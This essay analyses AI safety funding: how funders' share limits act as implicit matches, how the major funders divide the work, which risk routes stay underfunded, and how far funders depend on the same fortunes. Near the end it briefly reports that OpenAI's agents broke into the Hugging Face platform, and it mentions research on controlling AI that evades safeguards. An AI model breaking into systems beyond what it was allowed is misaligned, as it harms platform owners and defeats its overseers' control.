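A funder with a share limit considers who else is paying as well as what a project needs, unlike one that fills gaps or pays a fixed share. Suppose it will cover at most half of an organization's budget. Once the organization reaches that limit, it can get another dollar from the funder only by raising another dollar elsewhere, so the limit works like an unannounced matching grant.

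### A rule, a reluctance or the recipient's own choice

When donors hear that a large funder "won't go above 50%" of an organization's budget, this could mean three different things. The funder may refuse to pay more than half under any circumstances. It may be willing to pay more, but grow more reluctant as its share rises. Or the organization may have decided not to take more than half its money from one source, even if the funder would gladly pay more.

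GiveWell chose to limit its own funding from Good Ventures, and Good Ventures agreed. Under the plan in GiveWell's *Balancing support from Good Ventures vs. individuals* (2013), GiveWell would keep a budget for the organization it would be without Good Ventures, and raise about 80% of that budget from other donors. Good Ventures could still pay in full for anything GiveWell could drop if the two fell out, such as consultants on a particular cause.

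Two weeks later, GiveWell (2013) expected core costs of about $1.2 million over the next year and income of about $850,000, including $240,000 from Good Ventures. That contribution was 20% of the costs and 28% of the income. If Good Ventures had also covered the shortfall of about $350,000, it would have paid about 49% of core costs. GiveWell mentioned this possibility and warned that it might then do less for individual donors and study causes that Good Ventures found more promising than GiveWell did. The alternative was to hire more slowly.

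The effect of a limit also depends on which costs count towards it. GiveWell's 2015 board paper *Explanation of change in our request for funding from Good Ventures* shows that Good Ventures had given $240,000 in core support the year before, plus a research grant of about $650,000 that fell outside the limit. The limit therefore applied to only about 27% of the money.

By 2015 the Open Philanthropy Project accounted for about half of GiveWell's operating costs, and GiveWell changed its fundraising policy. According to GiveWell's *Change in our fundraising policy for the Open Philanthropy Project*, it would now ask Good Ventures for up to 20% of the cost of its top charities work and up to 50% of the cost of the Open Philanthropy Project, which together allowed Good Ventures to pay about 35% of operating costs. GiveWell also decided that no individual donor should provide more than 10% of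 its operating support. One past gift had exceeded that limit, so GiveWell planned to give away about $250,000 of its own unrestricted money.

Open Philanthropy's position on its own grantees was closer to reluctance. Karnofsky was asked on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity, about a supposed rule against paying more than 50%. He replied that he had seen odd claims online that the rule was absolute and that every outside dollar therefore brought in another. In fact, he said, Open Philanthropy was just nervous about being an organization's only funder. It paid more than half for many organizations in the effective altruism community, and sometimes 95%. He agreed that outside donations had some multiplying effect, but he didn't think it was one to one. (80,000 Hours was itself a case in point: Open Philanthropy was its largest funder, as 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on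 building aptitudes and kicking ass* discloses.)

Karnofsky also described "fair-share" calculations. Open Philanthropy sometimes estimated how much money from donors with similar long-term aims could go to an organization, calculated its own share of that money, and funded the same share of the organization's budget. That share was often closer to two-thirds than half, and he thought it might fall a lot.

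A two-thirds share can mean two different things for other donors. Suppose an organization needs $6 million and has raised $1 million elsewhere. If the large funder pays two-thirds of the need, which is splitting, it gives $4 million whatever the others do, and each outside dollar adds one dollar to the organization's budget. If it pays two-thirds of what the organization ends up with, it gives $2 million, the organization has only half of what it needs, and each outside dollar adds three dollars to the budget.

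A funder may also decide what share of a single organization's budget to cover. In 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $3.75 million over three years for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to keep advanced AI from harming people. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017) says the aim was to support about half of MIRI's annual budget. It doesn't explain why Open Philanthropy chose half, but it records continuing scepticism about MIRI's research, so the figure may reflect doubts about the work as much as concern for MIRI's independence. Open Philanthropy added $2.65 million over two years in 2019, and its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) says the amount was based on the combined judgements of a committee.

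### Reasons for a limit, and what they cost

The simplest reason for a funder to limit its share is to help the organization survive if that funder leaves. Abraham Rowe's *A robust earning to give ecosystem is better for EA* observes that many organizations in the effective altruism community get 95% or more of their money from one, two or three donors. Rowe found this more precarious than running a tiny charity with about 50 supporters, none of whom dominated its funding. He compares three ways to raise $1 million: $850,000 from one donor and the rest from smaller ones, $25 each from 40,000 people, or $10,000 each from 100 people. He prefers the last, because it needs little fundraising and no single donor can close the project by leaving.

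Suppose each donor has a 10% chance of stopping in any year. An organization with one donor has a 10% chance of losing all its income. An organization with 100 equal donors who decide independently usually loses about a tenth of its income, and its chance of losing a quarter or more is less than one in 10,000. The average loss is the same, but the organization with one donor is much more likely to close. But if many of the 100 donors held their wealth in shares of one company, as future donors from Anthropic may, a fall in the share price could make them all cut back at once.

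A strict limit can increase the damage when an organization loses one of its other donors. Suppose an organization has a $10 million budget, half of it from a large funder with a 50% limit. If another donor who gave $2 million leaves, the large funder also has to cut its grant by $2 million, and the budget falls by 40% instead of 20%. A funder that wants the organization to survive should therefore let its share rise for a year or two after such a loss.

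Another reason to limit a funder's share is to give the organization more freedom. Karnofsky thought that an organization with no other fundraising base would worry about annoying its funder, which would spoil the relationship on both sides. A commenter on *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?* claimed that this was already affecting policy work, because an AI policy group would avoid engaging with the political right for fear of losing all its Open Philanthropy money. This is a critic's guess about other people's behaviour, but Coefficient Giving has itself named some conservative policy groups as possibly a poor fit for Good Ventures, which gives such groups a reason to find other donors.

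A 50% limit does little to make an organization independent, since one that could lose half its income still has good reason to keep that funder happy. GiveWell set its limit at 20% so that it could survive a split with a funder without much disruption. Hoffman argued that GiveWell's dependence on Good Ventures was built into the way GiveWell and the Open Philanthropy Project were organized, and that leaving others to fund part of the top charities' needs didn't change this.

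GiveWell's other reason was accountability. It existed to serve large numbers of donors and thought it would lose sight of them if it stopped needing their money. This applies less to a laboratory that studies misalignment, because its donors aren't its customers. A laboratory benefits from a second funder more because somebody else checks the work and notices what the first funder missed. For example, Coefficient Giving says it was slow to act on its view that AI progress was making technical safety research more valuable, and was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had already been funding some.

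A group's political standing can depend more on who funds it than on how much each funder gives. Coefficient says that right-of-centre groups benefit from recognizably right-of-centre funders, and groups working on European policy from recognizably European ones. If association with a funder would damage a group, a 10% share might be as bad as a 50% share. If the group only needs to show local backing, one well-known local donor might be enough, however much the large funder gives.

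FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does technical safety research, announced in January 2026 that it had raised over $30 million from several funders, including Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Schmidt Sciences. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists independence and the ability to withstand changes in funding among the benefits of having several funders. It doesn't break the total down by funder, so an outside donor can't use it to tell whether any of them is near a limit on its share of the budget.

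Having many donors also has drawbacks. *Funding diversification is a tradeoff*, an essay from the charity incubator AIM, points out that one donor will always be the most sympathetic. Unless that donor has a hard limit, asking it for more is usually quicker and less stressful than finding a new one. The essay also says that organizations that grow quickly often end up with the least varied funding, and suggests that the most diversified are often those whose growth was limited by something other than money. FAR.AI planned to go from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year. An organization that doubles its costs while at a funder's limit also has to double what it raises from everyone else, when its managers have the least time for fundraising.

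### What an outside dollar unlocks

Suppose a large funder gives G, other donors give O, and the large funder limits its share of the budget to c. Then G is at most c × (G + O), so it is at most c/(1 − c) × O. When the limit binds, each additional dollar from other donors allows the large funder to give c/(1 − c) dollars more.

| Limit on the large funder's share | What an outside dollar unlocks | Outside money needed for a $10 million budget |
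|---|---|---|
| 20% | $0.25 | $8 million |
| One-third | $0.50 | $6.7 million |
| 50% | $1 | $5 million |
| Two-thirds | $2 | $3.3 million |
| 80% | $4 | $2 million |
| 95% | $19 | $0.5 million |

The large multipliers at the bottom of the table are less useful than they look. If a funder limits its share to 95%, the organization can fill its budget with very little outside money, and after that the limit no longer restricts the funder's grant.

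When a funder limits its share of an organization's budget, it may match another donor's gift or offset it, depending on whether the organization still needs money. For example, if an organization can use $4 million and a large funder will pay as much of that as a 50% limit allows, the large funder matches each of the first $2 million from other donors. After that, the organization has all it needs. If another donor then gives $500,000, the large funder cuts its grant to $1.5 million and the budget stays at $4 million.

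Coefficient Giving describes an implicit match of about one dollar from Good Ventures for each outside dollar, which fits grantees that want to get just under half their money from Good Ventures. A grantee that wanted no more than a third would get only 50 cents per outside dollar. Coefficient has also occasionally offered formal one-to-one matches to encourage grantees to find other donors, and has invited people who give more than $250,000 a year to AI safety to ask about them. Donors know how much a formal match will add to their gift, but with an implicit match they have to work out whether the limit binds and whether Good Ventures wants to give more.

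This is hard to judge from outside. In the comments on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a Coefficient recruiting post from May 2026, someone who had worked as a temporary grantmaker for the Survival and Flourishing Fund named five organizations that could each absorb another $10 million. A Coefficient grantmaker declined to discuss specific groups but gave four general reasons why a good grantee might still have a gap. An outside gift does something different in each case:

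- The grantee is looking for other funders, and "non-CG money is scarcer than CG money" (CG is Coefficient Giving). An outside dollar may unlock another one.
- The extra work would do some good, but less than Coefficient requires. An outside dollar adds a dollar, and Coefficient adds nothing.
- The grantee only recently became able to use more money, and Coefficient can't investigate every such claim every few months. An outside dollar helps now, but may reduce a later grant.
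- The grantee is waiting for Coefficient's staff to consider a renewal or expansion. Here too an outside dollar brings the work forward and may replace some of Coefficient's money later.

The grantmaker added that some funding gaps might not exist, because Coefficient had just approved a large grant and the news hadn't spread. To know what a gift will do, a donor therefore has to ask the organization whether it has a limit, and ask Coefficient whether it would give more if the limit allowed.

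Even when an outside donation does cause a large funder to give more, the funder would otherwise have spent that money on something else. Suppose a dollar does w units of good at the organization and v units in the large funder's next-best use. If each outside dollar leads the large funder to give L more dollars, its total effect is w + L × (w − v). At a 50% limit, L is 1, so if w is twice v, an outside dollar does three times as much good as a dollar spent on the next-best use. If w equals v, the match adds nothing.

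Coefficient says it can typically recommend grants to outside donors that are two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety funding. A one-to-one match alone would produce this range for organizations that are 1.5 to 3 times as cost-effective as that marginal funding. Coefficient doesn't derive its estimate this way, and the estimate also includes good projects that Good Ventures chooses not to fund.

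### When one funder has most of the money

A funder can easily keep to a 50% limit at a few organizations, but one that holds most of a field's money can't do so everywhere without leaving some of its money unspent. Suppose one funder has $90 million and everyone else has $10 million. With a 50% limit at every organization, the large funder can spend at most $10 million, a ninth of its money. The field then receives at most $20 million of the $100 million available.

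To spend everything, the large funder has to pay 90% of its grantees' budgets on average. Suppose there are ten organizations with budgets of $10 million each. If the other donors spread their money evenly, every organization depends on the large funder for 90% of its budget. If they instead give $5 million each to two organizations, those two depend on the large funder for 50% and the other eight for 100%. As long as the total from other donors is fixed, one organization can become less dependent on the large funder only if another becomes more dependent.

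Organizations can avoid this constraint by raising money that wouldn't otherwise have gone to the field, for example from governments or general science foundations. Appealing to existing safety donors may help one organization without reducing the field's dependence on its largest funder.

### Effects on the neglected route

Share limits do the most damage when routes are complementary and other donors neglect one of them. Suppose others give $20 million to misalignment, $20 million to misuse and $2 million to competition, and a large funder has $100 million. Each route costs the same to guard, and a single fund with all the money would put $47.3 million into each. The table uses the CES formula with equal weights to show what happens if the large funder spends as much as its limit allows. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

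| Large funder's limit | Totals for misalignment, misuse and competition | Left unspent | S if ρ = 0 | S if ρ = −1 | S in the weakest-link case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40, 40, 4 | 58 | 18.6 | 10 | 4 |
| Two-thirds | 60, 60, 6 | 16 | 27.8 | 15 | 6 |
| 80% | 66, 66, 10 | 0 | 35.2 | 23.0 | 10 |
| 50%, with competition exempt | 40, 40, 62 | 0 | 46.3 | 45.4 | 40 |
| None | 47.3, 47.3, 47.3 | 0 | 47.3 | 47.3 | 47.3 |

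With a 50% limit on every route, the large funder doubles whatever the others gave and so copies their neglect of competition, much as a dollar-for-dollar match would. The limit reduces its giving most where others give least, from $27.3 million to $20 million for misalignment and from $45.3 million to $2 million for competition. Raising the limit to 80% lets the funder spend all its money, but most of it goes to routes that already had the most funding.

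The limit does give other donors a strong reason to support competition work. In the weakest-link case, a dollar they give to competition raises S by two dollars, while a dollar they give to either of the other routes doesn't raise it at all. But they would have to increase their giving to competition tenfold, from $2 million to $20 million, to bring it level with the other two. A funder that keeps the limit to attract them is counting on that increase.

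The funder can give the unspent $58 million later, but by then the competition route may have too few organizations to use it.

### Exemptions, more organizations and falling shares

Exempting the neglected route from the limit recovers most of the loss. In the example, competition then has $62 million, more than it needs, while the other two routes have $40 million each. If the funder also raised its limit on misalignment and misuse from 50% to 58%, it could bring every route to $47.3 million. A funder in this position needs a moderate limit where other donors are active and little or no limit where they aren't.

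An exemption can weaken the incentive the limit was meant to create. If donors know that the large funder will step in wherever they give little, they have a reason to give little, as in the giver's dilemma, and some may stop funding safety work altogether. The funder could reduce the harm by deciding on exemptions organization by organization. Hoffman made this case about GiveWell's top charities. He thought GiveWell should have assessed them separately, since they had different donors and funding situations, instead of applying one 50–50 split to all of them.

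If the recipient sets the limit, the large funder can't waive it, but it can fund a second organization on the same route that is willing to depend on it. Adding organizations doesn't help by itself. If four groups split the $2 million from others and the large funder pays half of each group's budget, the route still gets $4 million. The route gets more when the groups are treated differently. One group could take all the outside money, accept $2 million from the large funder, and keep the independence it needs to criticize companies, governments or funders. Others, which build tools or train researchers, could rely entirely on the large funder and take its remaining $58 million. If a project can only work at a large scale, the outside money may be too small to support an independent group, and the route has to manage without one.

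A funder can also help an organization survive a split by promising money for the period afterward. In 2013, a reader suggested to GiveWell that Good Ventures guarantee it a fixed sum for some years if the two disagreed, so that GiveWell could grow faster. GiveWell replied that it had discussed the idea with Good Ventures, and that a precise enough agreement would partly solve the problem but would cost Good Ventures much more and wouldn't keep GiveWell accountable to individuals. For an AI safety laboratory, which has less need of individual donors, a guaranteed final year of funding could be better than a limit that leaves half its budget unfunded.

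A limit that falls each year suits new organizations, which often have only one possible funder at first. Suppose a funder pays 90% of a $4 million budget in the first year, 75% in the second and 50% in the third. The organization has to raise $400,000, then $1 million, then $2 million from others. If it still raises only $1 million in the third year and the funder holds to 50%, the budget drops to $2 million and half the staff may have to go. If the funder pays more than 50%, its next schedule will be less convincing. On a neglected route, the funder could avoid this choice by lowering its share only as other donors' total giving to that route grows.

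Limits have tended to loosen when an organization's work grew faster than its funding from other donors. GiveWell's limit rose from 20% to about 35% within two years. More donors would make limits easier to keep. By Manifund's estimates, Coefficient's share of giving by four large funders would fall from 82% in 2025 to 59% in 2026. If those four were the whole field and no funder could provide more than half of any organization's budget, Coefficient could spend up to 70% of its money in 2026, compared with less than a quarter in 2025.

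Some of the new money is less independent than it looks. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), the amount Coefficient directed from donors other than Good Ventures more than doubled in 2025. An organization that receives half its budget from Good Ventures and a quarter from donors whom Coefficient advises would keep the quarter if Good Ventures withdrew. But if Coefficient's grantmakers lost confidence in it, it could lose three-quarters of its budget at once.

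## How do the major AI safety funders divide the work, and what does the division miss?

A funder that wants to fill gaps needs to know what the others pay for. Nobody collects official figures on AI safety funding, and the best substitute is Manifund's list, which covered 13 funders in November 2026. The table gives its estimates in millions of dollars. One row combines five funders: Lightcone Commons, which runs shared grant rounds; BlueDot Impact, a training organization that also gives small grants; the GTR AI Safety Fund in Berlin; Manifund itself; and the Transformative AI Fund, which replaced the Long-Term Future Fund in August 2026.

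| Funder | 2025 | Expected 2026 | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Broad: technical safety, security, policy, training people |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Biological and cyber defences, safety of AI models, effects on young people |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | Advice to large donors, and its own funds |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | Misuse, cooperation between AI systems, AI welfare |
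| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 | Asia (including China) and Europe |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Restricting dangerous AI development, among others |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | Urgent gaps |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Academic research |
| Five others | 7 | 78 | Mostly small grants and shared rounds |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 | |
| UK Alignment Project (not in the total) | over £27 million in all | no yearly figures | Alignment research |

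On these figures, Coefficient's part falls from about 72% of the total in 2025 to 54% in 2026. The double counting, for example when Coefficient pays BlueDot and BlueDot gives the money out again, is probably small, since BlueDot expects to give only $11 million in 2026. (The Alignment Project is outside the total because two funders on the list, Schmidt Sciences and the Tactical Opportunities Fund, pay into it.)

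A bigger problem is that the 2026 column consists of expectations, several of them weak. The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalizing more than $130 million in grants for AI resilience, its name for this work, but by November it had not published a list. Longview's $200 million figure comes from a hiring page that it has since taken down. Macroscopic's $100 million is the most it plans to give across all its areas, including animal welfare. For the Tactical Opportunities Fund, Manifund relies on private communications, while its own grants database estimates $25 million. If the OpenAI Foundation gave only $130 million, Coefficient's share would be 58%.

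Coefficient's own figures also differ from Manifund's. Coefficient reports $351 million for 2025, covering technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, whereas Manifund added up two of Coefficient's public funds. Coefficient's $1 billion for 2026 includes money that grantees will spend in later years. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's figures are the most reliable because it publishes each recommendation, though it lowered its 2026 total by about $1.4 million after announcing it.

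The field has grown substantially since 2017, when AI safety spending totaled about $9 million, according to an estimate cited in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*.

### Why the funders don't all pay for the same things

Good Ventures turns down some grants that Coefficient Giving thinks are excellent. Coefficient cites grants to conservative groups working on AI policy as an example, and says the limits on what Good Ventures will fund have shifted over time. Coefficient also advises more than 20 other donors and can suggest such grants to them. As in the earlier examples with restricted funds, these limits do no harm as long as another funder is free to pay.

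Large foundations can't fund some political work. American charities may not pay for election campaigns at all. According to *Open Thread 451*, a September 2026 post on the widely read blog Astral Codex Ten, candidates and some partisan organizations can't accept certain kinds of institutional money and need small donors, even though the billionaires have "most of the obvious things covered". A person with $1,000 may therefore have an advantage over a foundation with $1 billion in this area.

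Other funders specialize because of where they are based. Astralis is a British nonprofit with a Swedish sister foundation, and it supports work such as the Singapore AI Safety Hub and the European team of the Institute for Law & AI. In autumn 2026, it ran a joint call for proposals with the Swiss funder Macroscopic on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) offers around $10 million, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2 million. European governments may listen more readily to groups with European money, so these funders may contribute more than the money itself.

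Staff time also affects how funders divide the work. Manifund estimates that about 75 people at Coefficient Giving work on AI safety, which means each of them has to give away roughly $13 million in 2026. BlueDot's fastest grants average about $3,000, and a Coefficient employee would need to make about 4,500 grants of that size in a year. Coefficient has instead moved towards larger grants, and says that most of its catastrophic-risk grants over $20 million date from 2026. In September it handed its programme for people changing careers to BlueDot, along with a grant to support it. This is the clearest case of a planned division of labour on Manifund's list, though Coefficient is funding both parts.

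Funders differ less in speed than they used to. The Tactical Opportunities Fund, which has about one full-time employee, has made more than 150 grants since 2023 and aims to fill urgent gaps. But a typical grant at Coefficient now needs approval from only one person besides its main investigator. Coefficient approved $10 million for an institute founded by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after their first conversation. Schmidt Sciences is slower. Two of its calls for safety research closed in May 2026 with decisions due that summer, but it had announced no winners by November.

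Funders also disagree about what would help. Jaan Tallinn, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's original backer, wants speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches. Schmidt Sciences aims to accelerate AI capabilities with much of its wider AI portfolio. Both pay for safety research, but they would split a common budget very differently. Some of the specialization may reflect this disagreement, as in the earlier example of two funds that weighted the routes differently.

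### Which routes the money reaches

None of these funders publishes its spending by route. They sort grants by kind of work, such as technical research, policy or training, and one kind of work can serve several routes. Manifund's database, Trace, tracks $3.5 billion in grants from more than 800 funders, but it itemizes only 9% of its estimated total for the Tactical Opportunities Fund. The next table therefore relies on the funders' stated priorities and published amounts.

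| Route | Funders that name it, or work close to it | Published amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | Coefficient, OpenAI Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, UK Alignment Project, GTR | Coefficient gave $157 million for technical safety in 2025 |
| Misuse (biological and cyber) | Coefficient, OpenAI Foundation, Macroscopic, GTR | Coefficient gave over $150 million for biosecurity in 2026, up to September |
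| Competition between companies or countries | Survival and Flourishing Fund, Astralis, Macroscopic, GTR | About $10 million in the call on middle powers, and a prize of $5–20 million for inspections |
| Concentration of power and gradual disempowerment | GTR | None by route. GTR has €50 million for all its work over three to seven years |

Misalignment has the most funders, but Coefficient's technical safety grants in 2025 were nearly 16 times as large as everything Schmidt Sciences gave to AI safety that year. Coefficient made much larger grants in 2026. The largest was $160 million for Resolution, which Geoffrey Irving leads. Coefficient also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they try to evade their safeguards. Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, received $68 million over three years.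 Its work could help on every route, because people working on each one need to know how fast AI is improving. The three grants make up about 30% of the $1 billion that Coefficient expected to commit.

The balance within Coefficient Giving's portfolio changed even before those grants. According to its annual letter, its technical safety giving rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. That raised technical safety's share of its combined giving to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding from 27% to 45%. Giving to security and fieldbuilding also grew, from $122 million to $194 million.

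Lists of AI safety funding understate the money that goes toward preventing misuse, because Coefficient keeps its biosecurity grants in a separate budget. That budget grew from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025 and passed $150 million in roughly the first eight months of 2026. Coefficient's plan for preventing engineered biological catastrophes includes better protective equipment, safer buildings, ways to detect unknown germs and faster medical treatments, all of which would help whether or not the attacker had used AI. A funder that balanced its grants using only the AI safety figures would therefore give too much to preventing biological misuse. Coefficient's published figures include no similar separate budget for cyber misuse, though the OpenAI Foundation has named it as a priority.

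Some of the work on competition depends heavily on Tallinn. The Survival and Flourishing Fund offers a prize for AI companies that begin inspecting each other's security under independent supervision. Tallinn will give at least $5 million, plus one dollar for every two that other funders give, up to another $5 million. The prize will reach $20 million only if other funders give $10 million.

American advocacy has a different problem. In *The Flood*, a July 2026 essay, Leicht argues that Washington has only a handful of AI safety advocacy groups, and that they mostly use the same narrow set of tactics. New donors would then have to overload those groups or keep their money. This is a commentator's judgement, without figures on how much the groups could absorb, but it fits Coefficient's view that organizations need time to hire and plan. If he is right, another large donation to an existing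 group would do less than paying for a new one with a different approach.

GTR, which the German investor Jan Beckers set up with his sister, is the only funder on the list whose published priorities explicitly include concentration of power. It also lists AI's gradual effects on human development and social behaviour. Its budget works out at between €7 million and €17 million a year, divided among at least six areas. Spending on this route is surely higher than the table suggests. The Survival and Flourishing Fund put $31.22 million through a "Freedom Track" and $8.02 million through a "Fairness Track" in 2026, but outsiders can't tell from the track names which grantees work on concentration of power. Even so, they can find less evidence of funding for this route than for any other.

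Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, agrees that there are critical problems "that no one owns" and is calling for people to found new safety organizations (*Project Tailwind*, 2026). It offers from $200,000 for developing an idea to more than $200 million for a proven team. Money is probably not what limits Coefficient here, so a smaller funder could help by looking for founders or paying for the early work that makes a proposal good enough.

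### Gaps that others filled, and gaps that stayed open

The best-documented gap was in technical safety, where Coefficient was slow to give more while the Tactical Opportunities Fund was already paying for some of the work. Peter Favaloro, a Coefficient grantmaker in this area, said the team had too few people to investigate grants and had trouble hiring technical experts. He added that when the team looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects ready for funding.

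In early 2025 Coefficient Giving opened a call for proposals on which it expected to spend about $40 million over five months. By the end of the year its technical safety grants had reached $157 million, $111 million more than in 2024. That increase was about seven times Manifund's estimate of the Tactical Opportunities Fund's total giving in 2025. A small funder could keep some projects going while the largest one was slow, but it couldn't replace the largest funder's spending.

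None of this looks like free-riding. Coefficient was slow to act on its own opinion and lacked the staff to spend more, but it wasn't waiting for somebody else to pay. A second funder with $100 million and a few technical grantmakers would have helped much more than better incentives between funders, which would have made little difference.

Small grants had a similar gap. The Long-Term Future Fund, which mostly supported individuals and new projects, gave $5–6 million a year in 100 to 200 grants until 2024. In 2025 it made only 20 grants, worth $1.2 million, and in August 2026 it closed. Applicants could still turn to Manifund's platform, which moved about $6 million to 144 projects in 2025, but BlueDot didn't begin giving at scale until 2026. By November it had made over 1,200 grants worth about $9 million. BlueDot could afford this partly because Coefficient had given it $25.6 million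 in 2025, out of the $71 million it has raised. Much of the recovery therefore came from Coefficient, the largest funder, paying an organization better equipped to handle thousands of applications.

A funding gap may be opening now at Tsimerman's institute, which wants to bring mathematicians into AI safety. Astral Codex Ten reported that the institute plans to hire 10 to 30 of them by January 2027 and to reach as many as 100 by that September. *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit*, Jackson's November interview in *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, reported that Coefficient had supplied the first $10 million and that the institute was still looking for other funders. If it finds none, either Coefficient will have to pay for nearly all of the planned growth or the institute will have to hire fewer people.

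Some gaps appear because announced money never arrives. The Navigation Fund, technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb's foundation, once said it was giving $20 million a year to AI safety. According to Manifund, this seems not to have happened, and the claim is no longer on the fund's website. Anyone who stayed out of an area because Navigation had promised to cover it would have left that area short. A safety fund that the large AI companies set up in 2023 with over $10 million has made no new grants in 2026 and appears to be winding down. Funders who respond to each other's plans should therefore give signed grants more weight than announced totals.

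Funders can also revise their plans upward. In a March 2026 letter, Coefficient warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, because some teams would concentrate on creating new organizations. Six months later it expected to commit almost three times as much as in 2025. A smaller funder that had planned its year around the March letter would have greatly overestimated how much room there was for its money.

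### Does an outside donor's money go further?

Coefficient estimates that it can typically point outside donors to grants that are two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grant. That gap is, in effect, a measure of how badly the division works, because if funders pooled their money and allocated it optimally, the last dollar would do equal good everywhere and no such grants would be left.

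How large the funding imbalance is depends on how complementary the routes are. Suppose Good Ventures can fund one route freely but not another, the two are equally important, and nothing else explains the difference in cost-effectiveness. In the CES formula, the last dollar on the neglected route is then worth (G₁/G₂)^(1−ρ) times as much as the last dollar on the other. If ρ = 0, a multiple of two to five means that the neglected route has a half to a fifth as much money as the other. If ρ = −1, the same multiple means that it has about 70% to 45% as much. When routes are strongly complementary, even a moderate shortage can make outside money several times as valuable.

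The estimate warrants some caution because Coefficient advises donors and published the figure in an article inviting more of them to get in touch. It also did not list the grants behind the estimate or explain how it measured cost-effectiveness. But it has seen far more proposals than anyone else in the field, including those Good Ventures declined, so its opinion about what remains unfunded is worth more than most.

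The estimate also dates from October 2025, and nobody has published an updated one. If Coefficient had to accept weaker grants to expand so quickly in 2026, Good Ventures' last dollar now does less good and the multiple should have risen. But by Manifund's figures the other funders will give over five times as much as in 2025, and they have probably taken some of the best opportunities that Good Ventures left, which would lower the multiple. A donor who wants to rely on this claim should ask Coefficient which grants it has in mind now and whether Good Ventures has declined them or hasn't reached them yet.

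### Are the funders independent?

Thirteen funders give a project more chances than one, but only if they don't depend on the same money or make the same mistakes.

*SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) names Tallinn as the Survival and Flourishing Fund's only funder that year. The fund's 2026 grants list names two, Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz. According to Manifund, Tallinn's part of the 2026 main round was $34.10 million, close to the $34.33 million that the fund recommended in 2025. Moskovitz added $29.03 million, or 46% of the round. All of the growth in the second-best-known source of AI safety grants therefore came from Moskovitz, whose fortune already paid for most of the best-known one.

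Moskovitz also appeared among the backers of the first Lightcone Commons round, which Manifund expected to distribute about $45 million. The launch announcement put his part at around $5 million and Tallinn's at $10 million. Adding Moskovitz's gifts to both rounds to Coefficient's billion would raise its 54% of the total to about 56%. (Some of that billion may come from other donors, so the part that depends on his and Tuna's fortune could be lower.)

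This is less worrying than it sounds, because Coefficient's staff don't choose the grants in either round. A project that Coefficient rejected can apply to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where other evaluators will judge it. But the applicant still isn't protected if Moskovitz loses money or changes his mind. The 2026 round did much more to diversify who chooses the grants than who pays for them.

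Shares in AI companies are a newer common source of funding. WFTV reports that Moskovitz and Tuna, who invested early in Anthropic, moved their stake into an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large part of OpenAI. Anthropic plans to set aside 5% of its shares for a public benefit fund, which would be worth about $75 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation of its November 2026 listing. Its founders have also pledged most of their own shares.

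These sums are very large relative to the field. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees would together hold about $370 billion for philanthropy. Giving away 10% a year would come to $37 billion, and if 5% of that went to AI safety, it would equal everything on Manifund's list for 2026. In *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, said he had "basically no idea" how much of this money Coefficient would handle and rejected the idea that Coefficient was the "Anthropic Foundation".

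The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that led a public statement criticizing Anthropic the day before the company's listing, thinks safety organizations already depend on Anthropic's money. Its *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* claims that Anthropic's leadership is "roughly" the field's only funder, and that this makes safety organizations reluctant to criticize the company. Manifund's figures don't support this claim for past funding. Coefficient gave most of the money in 2025, and most of Coefficient's money has come from a fortune made at Facebook. But Anthropic's founders could become the largest funders if a modest part of their pledge goes to safety, and an organization may already avoid criticizing a donor it hopes to have next year.

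Coefficient has tried to remove one conflict of interest. It has started to invest in companies that work on AI safety and biosecurity. Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) announced in October that, by default, Coefficient and Good Ventures will donate the shares to a charity that distributes bednets. Coefficient therefore has no financial reason to support AI policies that favour those companies. The arrangement covers only the new investments, and it does not address the conflict of interest of a donor whose whole fortune is in AI shares.

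Such donors may also all have to cut back at once. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that Redwood Research, which helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, depends on philanthropy. Coefficient gave it $36.6 million in November 2025. TNW argues that if the next wave of philanthropy consists of AI shares, the budget for checking AI companies will shrink whenever their share prices fall.

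In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Manifund's founder asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose around 80% of their value within two years (Chen 2026). One commenter got an estimate of 10% from Claude and would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are heavily exposed to AI, in addition to the obvious cases of company employees and the OpenAI Foundation. Another commenter suggested that these losses might not matter, since safety money would be worth much less in a world where AI had stalled. That depends on why prices fell. Safety work becomes less urgent if AI progress slows, but it may be as urgent as ever if prices fall because a company causes a disaster, or because a government shuts one down and hands its market to another.

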